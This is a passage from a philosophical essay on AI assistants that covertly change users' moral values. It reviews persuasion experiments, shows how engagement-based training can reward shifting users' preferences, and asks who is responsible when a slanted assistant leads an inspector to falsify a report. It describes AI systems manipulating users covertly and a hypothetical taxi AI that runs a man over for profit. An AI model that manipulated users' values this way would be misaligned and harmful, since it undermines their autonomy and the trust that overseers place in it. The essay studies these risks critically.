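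The article seems to print the standard deviation where *d* should be. For the stricter ratings at two weeks, it gives *d* = 2.269 and *p* = 0.008, where *p* is the probability of seeing a difference this large if there were no real effect. An effect of that size in 26 people would give a far smaller *p*. If 2.269 is the standard deviation, the average change of 1.48 points gives almost exactly the printed *p* after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, and *d* is about 0.65. Recalculated the same way, the immediate effect is about 0.79 rather than the printed 1.576. These effects are still substantial, but they don't support the article's claim that the influence grew stronger over the two weeks.

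Regression to the mean is another difficulty, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where chance would tend to take them anyway. Someone who gives the manager an 8 because she is in a bad mood will probably give a lower rating next time, whoever she has talked to in between. The index does not correct for this. It counts any move towards the middle as positive after a steered conversation, but after a neutral one it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression from the two ends of the scale would largely cancel out.

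Teng and colleagues tried to rule out regression to the mean by analyzing the high and low ratings in the neutral rounds separately. Neither kind changed significantly during the five minutes, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell without any persuasion (*p* = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression. Some of the leniency at two weeks would probably have appeared anyway. The check compares the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but a claim about lasting change needs a comparison of the first with the third.

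The neutral chats also differed from the steered ones in topic. People who talked about dogs and cats did not spend those five minutes thinking about the manager. People who give extreme ratings may soften them once they think about the details, even if nobody is steering them. To separate this effect from that of the steering, the experiment would have needed a chatbot that discussed the manager without a hidden aim.

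### Did anyone notice?

Teng and colleagues say that participants were unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that participants found the steering chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. But a customer can find a car salesman likeable and convincing and still know that he wants to sell her a car. Teng and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they thought the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

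Asking people whether the system tried to influence them would also have raised problems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people can be wrong about how a system works, and that the question itself may encourage them to say yes. People can also be only partly aware of manipulation. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of a manipulative chatbot. One had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." Many found the chatbot so obvious that the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

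In that experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without being told that it had a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface that labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained its aim. Their beliefs shifted 78 per cent less towards that aim than those of people who saw only the conversation.

This suggests that the secrecy made Ruth less able to resist, since people resist more when they can see what is happening, but we can't infer how much more she would have resisted in the open-argument variant. The interface also warned people that the chatbot's aim was harmful, which gave them a good reason to distrust its advice, whereas an assistant that argued openly for loyalty might have seemed trustworthy. And Smith and colleagues measured people's beliefs, not their values.

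### Rules and consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for something closer to a change in moral outlook. They programmed two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM). The deontological version reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, even where breaking them would do more good. The utilitarian version reasoned about which choice would produce the most well-being overall.

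The researchers measured people's own inclinations with process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. A single answer to a dilemma can be ambiguous. Suppose someone refuses to break a man's arm to reach a child trapped in a burning car. She may care a lot about the rule against harming people, or she may care little about consequences. The method therefore also asks about similar acts that achieve much less, such as breaking the man's arm to save a suitcase. The rule and the consequences both count against the act when it would save only a suitcase, but they conflict when it would save the child.

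The method assumes that concern for consequences settles a person's answer with probability *U*. If it doesn't, the rule against harm settles the answer with probability *D*. If neither does, she accepts the harm. Let *S* be the share of suitcase-like dilemmas in which she rejects the harm, and *C* the share of child-like ones. She rejects the harm in a suitcase-like dilemma if either consideration settles her answer, but in a child-like one only if the rule does. So:

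*S* = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*C* = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first, and then rearranging the second, gives the two inclinations:

*U* = *S* − *C*

*D* = *C* / (1 − *U*)

Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 9 of 10 suitcase-like dilemmas and 6 of 10 child-like ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her *D* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. After a few conversations she still rejects the harm in 9 of the suitcase-like dilemmas but in only 3 of the child-like ones. Her *U* has doubled to 0.6, while her *D* has fallen only to 0.75. She accepts many more harmful acts, but the rule against harm matters to her almost as much as before. *D* is undefined for someone who always does what the consequences favour, because her *U* is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded a handful of people for this reason.

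In Study 1, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two LLMs, chosen at random, and then answered it again. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas alone. Immediately after the discussions, people who had used the deontological LLM had a stronger deontological inclination than the others (*d* = 0.90), and people who had used the utilitarian one had a stronger utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.98). A *d* of 0.90 means the average person in one group scored higher than roughly four fifths of the other group. Two weeks later, *d* had fallen to 0.53 for the deontological inclination and 0.73 for the utilitarian one. These figures, unlike those in the Hong Kong experiment, agree with the printed *t* values.

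The article describes the decay as slight, but the deontological gap shrank by about two fifths and the utilitarian one by about a quarter.

Study 1 assigned participants to an LLM at random, so it can show that the choice of LLM made a difference. But no group answered the dilemmas without an LLM, so the study is less able to show how far either LLM moved people from where they would otherwise have been. Practice with the dilemmas might also have changed their answers, though it is unlikely to have made one group more deontological and the other more utilitarian.

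People also discussed the same dilemmas they were later tested on. Someone may have remembered deciding that it was all right to break the man's arm, without having become more utilitarian about anything else. Including new dilemmas at the final stage would have helped to show whether the change went beyond the cases discussed.

Lyu and colleagues don't say in the main text what participants knew about how the LLM was programmed. If participants could tell that it always argued from the same principle, they were in much the same position as Ruth in the open-argument variant. The experiment shows that an LLM with a consistent moral outlook can influence people's answers, but not that it did so covertly.

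Study 2 added a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. The rest of its 274 American participants discussed them with either the deontological LLM or the utilitarian one. Compared with the control group, people who used the deontological LLM were more deontological (*d* = 0.77) and less utilitarian (*d* = −0.75), although in Study 1 the utilitarian inclination of that LLM's users had hardly changed. People who used the utilitarian LLM became more utilitarian (*d* = 0.67).

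Participants then rated 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering, such as compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and a ban on most private gun ownership. None of these had come up in the conversations. By raising people's deontological inclination, the deontological LLM seems to have made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The estimated effects ranged from about a fifth of a point to half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian LLM had no detectable effect of this kind, perhaps because people who care about consequences can disagree about what a policy would lead to.

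These estimates come from a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through a measured intermediate step and the part that does not. The experimenters randomly assigned people to LLMs but did not assign their inclinations, so something else that the conversations changed, such as general caution about drastic measures, could have affected both the inclinations and the votes. Study 2 also had no follow-up.

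### Is a new answer a new value?

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers. Passing wants are at the top, followed by goals, long-term commitments about what sort of person to be, and abstract values that shape choices across many areas of life. The deeper layers usually change more slowly, and the same answer on a questionnaire can come from any layer.

Someone who lowers her rating of the manager from 7 to 6 may care as much about fairness as before. She may just have realised that he was under pressure from his family. On Mele's thin definition, her values have changed only if she is now less drawn to fairness or less convinced that it is good. The Hong Kong experiment gives little evidence of this, since it covered only eight particular acts and the judgements about punishment hardly changed. The process dissociation scores are better evidence,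 because they combine answers to 20 dilemmas and were associated with different views on policies that nobody had discussed. Even so, a few hours of talk about extreme situations may not change the commitments that someone acts on at work.

An investigator who suspected a change like Ruth's would want her to rank loyalty and honesty in many unrelated situations. If she now covers for colleagues but still tells her sister the unwelcome truth, the assistant may have changed her view of one kind of case without changing her general ranking. A questionnaire might itself influence her, as Kanwal and Tran note, because people often work out what they prefer while answering. So the investigator should also look at what Ruth did when nobody was asking about her values.

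### From opinion to action

Ruth also falsified a report, which a changed answer alone doesn't explain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI persuasion affects what people do with real money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had had a neutral conversation, those who had talked to the AI system Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

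So a conversation with an AI system can change what someone does minutes later. But the researchers had told the system to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Someone who learns that 50 pence buys more than she thought may give it without caring any more about children than before. Ruth's values might also be unchanged if the assistant had only persuaded her that forgotten valve tests rarely matter.

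The same article has the longest follow-up of any of these experiments. In its studies of political opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and conversations with AI systems moved their ratings by 12.9 points on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later, 1.9 points of that change remained. The conversations about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

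Ruth came back every day, which weakens an argument the operator's lawyer could make from this fading, that nothing an assistant wrote last year still matters. Suppose, as before, that each of 540 conversations moves her a tenth of a point towards loyalty, and that each shift fades at a steady rate that leaves 1.9 points out of 12.9 after ten months. She ends up about 15 points further towards loyalty, compared with 54 if nothing faded. Real opinions probably don't fade so regularly, and people may get used to an assistant's habits and stop responding to them. The calculation shows only that daily contact can maintain a change that a single conversation would not.

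### Shaping that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, researchers chose the direction in which the chatbot pushed. The results therefore provide some evidence about variant (a), where the operator wanted users to put loyalty first. In variant (b) nobody wanted this, so the investigator needs to know how training could produce a slant unintentionally.

Suppose developers train a system to maximise the total minutes a user spends talking to it over two days. If it serves her present tastes, she talks for 5 minutes each day, for a total of 10. If it spends the first day interesting her in something new, she talks for only 3 minutes that day, but her tastes change and she talks for 9 minutes the next day, for a total of 12. Training therefore favours changing her tastes, although nobody asked for this and the reward is based only on minutes.

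Training would not favor changing her if it rewarded each day separately, since 5 minutes would score higher than 3, or if it counted tomorrow's minutes at less than half of today's. The system must also be able to change her. If its attempts succeed less than half the time, and she talks for 5 minutes on the second day when they fail, it gets more minutes on average by serving her existing tastes.

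Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. They trace the worry about such incentives to earlier work on recommender systems, which choose what people see online. David Krueger and colleagues in 2020, and Carroll and other colleagues in 2022, argued that these systems could gain by making users more predictable. The 2022 paper also tried to estimate how users' preferences would have shifted without the recommender, because some change would have happened anyway.

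A developer could try to remove the incentive by judging both days by the tastes the user started with. If the second day's conversation is worth only 2 by those tastes, changing her tastes scores 5 in total, while serving her existing tastes still scores 10. But a system trained this way would also avoid introducing her to music she would come to love. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious.

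An assistant can also hold someone's values in place. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a mathematical model in which an assistant gradually learns a user's values and pulls her towards its picture of them, which is always somewhat out of date. Suppose Ruth has just moved 10 points towards loyalty for reasons of her own, but the assistant still treats her as she was. Each day it pulls her back by a fifth of the gap between her values and its picture of them, and corrects the picture by a tenth of the gap. If nothing else affects her, she settles about 3.3 points from where she started, losing two thirds of the change. These figures are invented, and the model has not been fitted to data about people, but the model shows how an assistant that faithfully serves someone's values could stop her from revising them.

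An incentive to change people's values doesn't prove that a system acts on it. Carroll and colleagues note that the system may have had too little data or training to discover the behaviour that would be rewarded. An assistant may also change people's values without being rewarded for it. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of single replies. If users like warm replies about loyalty, training will favour such replies, even though it doesn't reward the assistant for changing what users value later.

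### Looking at real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Training on user approval could therefore encourage such conversations. But users may also approve because the assistant helped them, or because they wanted somebody else to decide.

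Four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Few people outside the company could have seen so many private conversations. The researchers found severe potential for distorting users' moral judgements in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. The potential was most severe when users relied entirely on the assistant for moral judgement, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical advice.

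Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying she regretted following the assistant's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted moral judgements. They treat these figures as lower limits because people who regret something often don't return to tell the assistant.

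This method has a deeper limitation in cases like Ruth's, because she never handed over her judgement and has nothing to regret now that she agrees with the ranking. The more completely an assistant changes someone's values, the less likely that person is to complain about it. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, while the slant in Ruth's case shows only when someone compares many of them. They found no distorted moral judgements, but this is very weak evidence that cases like hers don't occur. To find such cases, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, measure their values at the start, and compare them with similar people who used a different assistant or none.

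### From a group to Ruth

Even a perfect study of this kind would give the investigator only figures about groups, and an average doesn't show who changed. In the Hong Kong experiment, the lenient ratings fell by half a point on average immediately after the conversation. Everyone may have moved half a point, or one participant in eight may have moved four points while the rest didn't move. In the second case, Ruth could resemble either the participant who changed or the seven who didn't.

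Figures on what people do are more useful. Suppose a trial randomly assigns inspectors either a neutral assistant or one that favours loyalty. Later, each inspector has the opportunity to protect a colleague by falsifying a report. Of those with the neutral assistant, 6% do so, compared with 9% of those with the assistant that favours loyalty.

Because the inspectors were assigned at random, about 6 in every 100 users of the slanted assistant would have falsified a report anyway. At most 6 of the 9 who did falsify one are among them, so at least 3 of the 9, or a third, would not have done it without the slant. In general, this minimum share is the difference between the two groups' rates divided by the higher rate.

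The true share could be larger. The slanted assistant may have deterred some people from falsifying reports, perhaps because they noticed the slant and became more careful. If it stopped 2 of the 6 who would otherwise have falsified a report, then only 4 of the 9 who did so would have done so anyway, and the slant made the difference for the other 5. So if the investigator knows only that Ruth used the slanted assistant and falsified a report, the investigator should put the probability that the slant made the difference at a third or more. These figures alone don't show whether that probability is above one half. They would show that it is if more than 12 in 100 users of the slanted assistant had falsified reports.

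In practice, people are rarely assigned at random to use an assistant, and those who talk to one every evening may be lonelier or under more pressure at work. Suppose inspectors at understaffed sites are more likely to use it, and 8 in 100 of the inspectors who use it would have falsified a report anyway. Then the minimum share falls from 3 in 9 to 1 in 9. The investigator would have to compare users with other inspectors in similar jobs, and she could still miss a difference that nobody had recorded. An operator may have better evidence than it realises, because companies often test two versions of a product on randomly chosen users.

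What the investigator knows about Ruth can also change the estimate. Among inspectors with a long record of honest reports, perhaps only 1 in 100 would falsify a report without the slant and 4 in 100 with it. The minimum share is then three quarters. But narrower groups contain fewer people, and if the trial had only 100 such inspectors on each side, the difference between 1 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

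Dates may help more than further statistics. The assistant is a more likely cause if Ruth began to excuse colleagues a few weeks after an update made it warmer about loyalty, and a less likely one if her sister remembers her making the same excuses before she ever used it. The investigator can also check whether Ruth repeated examples from the conversations to other people, though she may have done so because she already agreed. It is worth asking Ruth why she changed, but she didn't notice the pattern at the time and can't be expected to reconstruct it now.

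None of this would show that she has an excuse, since an open argument can change what someone does just as a hidden slant can.

### The stories and the evidence

| What the stories stipulate | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| The person's values change | Ratings of particular acts shifted in Teng and colleagues, and broader moral inclinations in Lyu and colleagues. Neither experiment tested the commitments people live by |
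| The new values last | Some effects were still there after two weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect on political opinions was gone within ten months |
| She doesn't know what is happening | Neither experiment on moral judgements established this. Exposing a chatbot's tactics and aims greatly reduced its effect on beliefs in Smith and colleagues |
| The influence builds up over 18 months | The experiments used brief conversations, and Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time |
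| Nobody intended the change, as in variant (b) | Training can create an incentive for it, and users tend to approve of some worrying replies. Nobody has yet traced a change in a person's values to either |
| She acts on her new values | AI persuasion increased donations straight away, possibly by changing beliefs. A shift in moral inclinations went with different voting intentions |
| She would otherwise have refused | Comparing groups can give a minimum probability for this, but only if the groups are otherwise alike |

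## Deciding who is responsible instead

Suppose the investigator concludes that the assistant changed Ruth, and that she had so little chance to notice that she deserves hardly any blame. The valve has failed and injured a maintenance worker, whose family ask who is to blame if Ruth isn't. Her colleague says it must be the AI, since it made her the way she is.

The fact that one person has an excuse doesn't show that someone else is to blame. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe a woman called Abegail who steps on your foot only because someone pushed her. She has an excuse whether that person pushed her out of spite or because he tripped on a kerb, but if he tripped, nobody is to blame for your sore foot.

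Blaming someone else wouldn't reduce what Ruth deserves either, just as the guilt of a man who hires a killer doesn't reduce the killer's. If we scored blame from 0 to 100, the scores for Ruth and the manager who ordered the loyalty setting wouldn't have to add up to 100. They could be 100 and 100, 20 and 100, or 20 and 0. Compensation is different because one person's payment reduces what is left for others to pay. If the worker's treatment costs £40,000 and the operator pays all of it, Ruth no longer has to pay for it. People who are used to splitting bills may expect blame to work the same way.

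The investigator therefore has to consider separately the responsibility of the AI, the people who trained it and the people who ran it. She should also consider the man who forgot to test the valve, since his responsibility has nothing to do with the AI.

If she blames the AI by mistake, she may stop looking for anyone else. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for when nobody is responsible but people don't notice because they wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) similarly warns that holding an algorithm responsible may only shield others from liability. An operator would probably be happy for the worker's family to be angry with its chatbot instead of with the operator.

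### Can a designed system be responsible?

Philosophers who deny that machines can be responsible usually name something machines lack, such as feelings or an understanding of right and wrong. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä point out that engineers can always promise to build the missing thing into the next model. They therefore imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and is aware of the consequences of its actions. They still doubt that it is responsible, because of how it came to be that way. They defend the same view in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

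Hakli and Mäkelä rely on a condition that Mele published in 1995. Roughly, a value is compelled if the person can't get rid of it or significantly weaken it, and didn't arrange to have it. Mele imagines a devil who creates someone with such values already in place. The creature had no capacities for the devil to bypass, but its values are still compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä can therefore extend the excuse to robots. A view based on bypassing can't excuse a robot on the grounds that it was designed, just as it can't excuse Ernie.

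Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot doesn't escape the argument by learning from experience, because it couldn't start learning without some goal, such as a reward function, which scores outcomes for the robot to maximise. Its designers chose that goal, and the robot can't drop it. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he starts to feel uncomfortable, gives up nearly all his old values and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine a robot doing this.

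An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that people's characters may well be determined, but that the kind of determination matters. But they also say a compelled value needn't come from another agent, which makes their answer harder to defend. A baby doesn't choose to dislike pain or to want company. She may never be able to shed either attitude, and both affect what she learns later. If compelled starting goals rule out responsibility, it is hard to see how she could ever become responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that she will be able to question most of the values she builds on these goals, as the mercenary did. But they grant that their robot can reflect on its values, so perhaps it could do the same.

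In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) objects that Hakli and Mäkelä answer the wrong opponents. They defend compatibilism, but Frankfurt and Fischer are already compatibilists who think that a designed agent can be responsible. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Each of the main replies to cases like Ernie's allows designed agents to be responsible, but designing a responsible agent is harder on some of these replies than on others.

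We can work out roughly what each reply would require. On Frankfurt's view, engineers would have to build something that has the will it wants to have. This might be very difficult, but doing so on purpose would not count against the result. Fischer would also want the system to see itself as a fair target for resentment and gratitude, and to base this belief on its own evidence, so a belief that engineers simply installed might not count. Engineers would also have to be careful about retraining the system later, because if it already had values of its own, retraining might do to it what the psychologists did to Sally.

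A soft-line reply to Ernie's case is more demanding. On Deery and Nahmias's account, a system is responsible only if its designers are not the source of what it does. If a company can reliably make its assistant behave as it wants, the company is the source. The less control the makers have over an assistant, then, the better a candidate it is for blame. In the 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen favours a reply of this kind and concludes that designed systems generally aren't responsible, though some could be. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to create a responsible one is to let artificial agents evolve.

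Designing an agent might wrong it even if the agent is responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen discusses Chomanski's view that programming artificial people to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans is manipulative, because it leaves them with only one realistic career. Such a servant would have a complaint against its programmers, but it could still be to blame if it poisoned a guest. Similarly, Ruth can have a complaint against the operator and be to blame for the report.

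### Why excuse Ruth and not the assistant?

If Ruth is excused because somebody engineered one of her values, the assistant seems to have a better excuse, since engineers gave it all of its values. Whether it does depends on what is supposed to excuse Ruth.

One possible difference is that engineers designed the assistant, but nobody designed Ruth. In the thesis, Gudmunsen counts an agent as designed only if its makers gave it a function that explains a good deal of what it does. Dogs may qualify because people have selectively bred them for so long. A woman whose genes a doctor altered to protect her from cancer doesn't qualify, because the change explains hardly any of her behaviour. By this standard, the assistant was designed, while whoever shaped Ruth only altered her.

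The table shows how several possible excuses apply to Ruth and to an assistant that, for the sake of argument, has all the capacities Hakli and Mäkelä grant their robot.

| Possible excuse | Does Ruth have it? | Does the assistant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| It lost settled values without a fair chance to notice | Yes, at least in part | No, unless it had values before someone changed them |
| It can't shed the values it acts on, and didn't arrange to have them | Probably not, since she could have dropped her ranking | Yes, if it can't change its basic goals |
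| Someone gave it a function that explains most of what it does | No | Yes |
| Someone else is the source of what it did | Only if the operator was set on this particular report | Yes, if its makers could reliably bring about the slant |

The last excuse may not be available to the assistant in variant (b), because nobody there decided that it should favour loyalty.

Ruth's colleague needs an excuse that she has and the assistant lacks. Only the first excuse fits, because the assistant had no settled values to lose, but that doesn't show that it is to blame. A toaster has no settled values to lose either, and we don't blame toasters. He would also have to show that the assistant meets the conditions for responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä assumed for the sake of argument that their robot had the necessary capacities. We have no such reason to assume that the assistant Ruth used has them.

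### What the assistant may lack

Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms can't be morally responsible because they don't feel anything. On her view, you have to know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt someone, and a being without feelings can't value anything. An assistant might then rank loyalty above honesty without caring about either.

Gudmunsen's thesis includes a reply to arguments of this kind. We don't know which non-human beings are conscious, but we seem able to judge competently whether they are moral agents. If so, Gudmunsen argues, consciousness can't be a condition for moral agency. But something can be a condition even if we can't easily check it. Most of us can't tell a good forgery from a real banknote, but a note still has to come from the right printer to be genuine. Perhaps we judge animals and machines by their behaviour because we have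 no better evidence.

A system might also understand moral questions in some sense but lack the control needed to be responsible. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) accepts that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgements, but denies that this gives them relevant control over what those judgements are about. Similarly, a football commentator can judge every pass correctly without being able to affect the match.

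Altehenger and colleagues think that some AI systems can nevertheless be blameworthy in a more limited sense. They imagine a self-driving taxi called Tesber, whose main goal on the road is to maximise profit. In a dark, narrow lane it detects a man lying in the street. Stopping or turning round would take time, the passengers aren't looking, and nobody will find out, so it runs him over. If a human driver did this for the same reasons, we would say he didn't care about the man's life. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber literally doesn't care about the man's life either.

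Altehenger and colleagues use Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory of what people want for its own sake. On this theory, someone can be blameworthy if he acted as he did because he lacked a good desire, such as the desire to avoid killing people. Altehenger and colleagues therefore need to show that a machine can have desires at all, and they consider several accounts of desire. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system that tends to reinforce behaviour when it registers that thing. Many AI systems already learn this way, so a taxi that learns from profit could want profit.

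They also need to show that the missing desire explains the killing. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, but it would be silly to say they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and then it would have stopped. Likewise, the developers of Ruth's assistant might have trained it to want users to hear both sides, and it would then have chosen its examples more evenly.

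But Altehenger and colleagues only discuss whether it is fitting to disapprove of an agent and think badly of it because of what it did. They say an agent can be blameworthy in this sense without deserving punishment. They also think such blame can be useful even if the machine can't respond to it, for example by starting a conversation among other people about what the machine did. So the worker's family may be right to call the assistant manipulative, but it doesn't follow that the assistant deserves blame in the sense we have been asking about.

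The argument also works against Ruth's colleague. On this account, Tesber is blameworthy because of what it cares about and what it doesn't, however it came to be that way. Ruth signed because she cared too little about honesty, so she is blameworthy in the same sense. Her colleague can't excuse her because of her history if he ignores history when he blames the assistant.

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* recommends leaving accountability with people and institutions unless there is independent evidence that a system has the relevant control and understands norms. This is a sensible approach to Ruth's assistant. In the meantime, the operator can retrain it or switch it off, whether or not it deserves either.

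### What the people behind it knew

In variant (a), the managers set out to change what users cared about and hid this from them. Unless they have an excuse of their own, they are to blame for doing this to Ruth. They had never heard of the valve, but they may also share the blame for the false report if they could have expected something like it. They should have foreseen that someone might cover for a friend if they advertised the assistant to inspectors, but not if they sold it to teenagers for planning birthday parties.

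The developers in variant (b) did not intend any of this, so the investigator has to ask whether they were negligent, that is, whether they failed to take reasonable care. As with John and the treadmill, ignorance is a poor excuse if they overlooked a clear warning. Researchers have warned since 2020 that training can reward a system for changing its users, so a developer in 2026 has less excuse for missing the risk than one in 2016 had.

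Suppose the developers could have run 1,000 pairs of test conversations, identical except that one user defends loyalty and the other defends honesty, and compared how warmly the assistant replied. If this would have taken an afternoon and revealed the slant, they have little excuse for not doing it. They have a much better excuse if they ran the test and found nothing because the slant appeared only after someone had used the assistant for months. They need not have foreseen Ruth's report in particular, as long as they should have realised that a consistent slant might lead some users to do things they would otherwise refuse to do.

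It may be hard to find anyone who knew enough. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, point out that when a person manipulates us we usually know who it was, but online it may not make sense to ask who did it. They describe work by Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, who regard manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent phenomenon that we can't trace to any individual's intentions.

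In Ruth's case, one engineer may have rewarded longer conversations, while a manager set a target for daily use. Thousands of users gave warm replies a thumbs-up, and a tester checked only for insults. None of them did anything terrible. But if someone's job was to look at how these decisions worked together and she never did, she may be more to blame than the others.

The investigator could blame the company instead. Many people think companies can be responsible in their own right. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree. They argue that a group's members create it for their own purposes and that it can act only through them, so ultimate responsibility lies with the members. Even if the company is to blame, this doesn't settle whether the manager is also to blame, for the same reason that blaming the manager doesn't settle whether Ruth is.

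### When nobody could have known

Suppose the developers were careful, no test revealed the slant, and nobody had reason to expect it. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004 out of concern about learning machines whose behavior their makers can't predict. Altehenger and colleagues explain that the gap arises if designers and users have too little control or knowledge to be responsible for what a system does, and the system can't be responsible either.

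Philosophers disagree about how often such gaps occur. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* cites Johnson's view that they appear only if people decide to build and use systems they can't understand or control. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. Likewise, we can judge a company's decision to give millions of people an assistant without any way to detect changes in their values. This reply is less helpful if nobody had reason to suspect such changes. The company may then have done nothing wrong, like a pharmacist who sold a new drug before anyone suspected its side effects.

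Designers could also take responsibility in advance for any harm their systems cause, even if they don't meet the usual conditions for blame. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* places responsibility with the people who design AI systems and delegate tasks to them. Altehenger and colleagues mention that Luciano Floridi would assign responsibility without fault to every agent in the network that produced the harm. Each of these proposals could give the injured worker someone to turn to. But accepting responsibility in advance doesn't make a developer blameworthy for a slant she couldn't have foreseen, just as paying for a window that a guest broke doesn't make the host guilty of breaking it.

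Having nobody to blame is more worrying in a case like Ruth's than after a storm, because companies might benefit from it. If developers were to blame only for effects they knew about, they would have an incentive not to run the test. So the investigator needs to find out whether they could have known about the slant and why they didn't.

### How the law treats the shaper and the shaped

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute an intention to an AI system in law. One is to look at what its designers intended, which would work in variant (a). Another is to look at its foreseeable effects, which might work in variant (b). A court could then say that an assistant manipulated someone without deciding whether it has a mind, and therefore without showing that it deserves blame.

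Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a system's aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. Because an effect can be enough, the ban might cover variant (b), though lawyers could dispute whether a by-product of training is "purposefully" manipulative. An explanatory recital says that the company need not have intended the harm, but makes some allowance for influences outside the system that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen or controlled.

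Regulators could fine the operator if it broke this rule. But the rule applies to those who provide or use such systems, and it would not give Ruth a defence if prosecutors charged her over the report.

Some well-known defendants have argued, with little success, that other people reshaped their minds. In 1974 a small militant group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped Patricia Hearst, the granddaughter of a newspaper magnate. About two months later she took part in one of the group's bank robberies. At her trial in 1976, her lawyers argued that she had acted under duress and that her captors had brainwashed her, but the jury convicted her.

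Lee Boyd Malvo was 17 when he and a much older man, John Allen Muhammad, carried out sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. His lawyers pleaded insanity, arguing that Muhammad had indoctrinated him. In 2003 a jury in Virginia convicted him of murder but chose life imprisonment instead of death. Another jury had already convicted Muhammad, so the law held both of them guilty.

In the English case *R v Chail* (2023), Jaswant Singh Chail had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. He pleaded guilty, so the judge only had to decide the sentence. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic and gave him nine years in custody, starting in a psychiatric hospital. Ruth isn't ill, so she couldn't rely on that part of his case.

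Courts have also begun to consider claims against the companies. A mother sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The ruling did not establish that anyone was at fault. A court would still have to ask separately what each defendant had done and could have foreseen.
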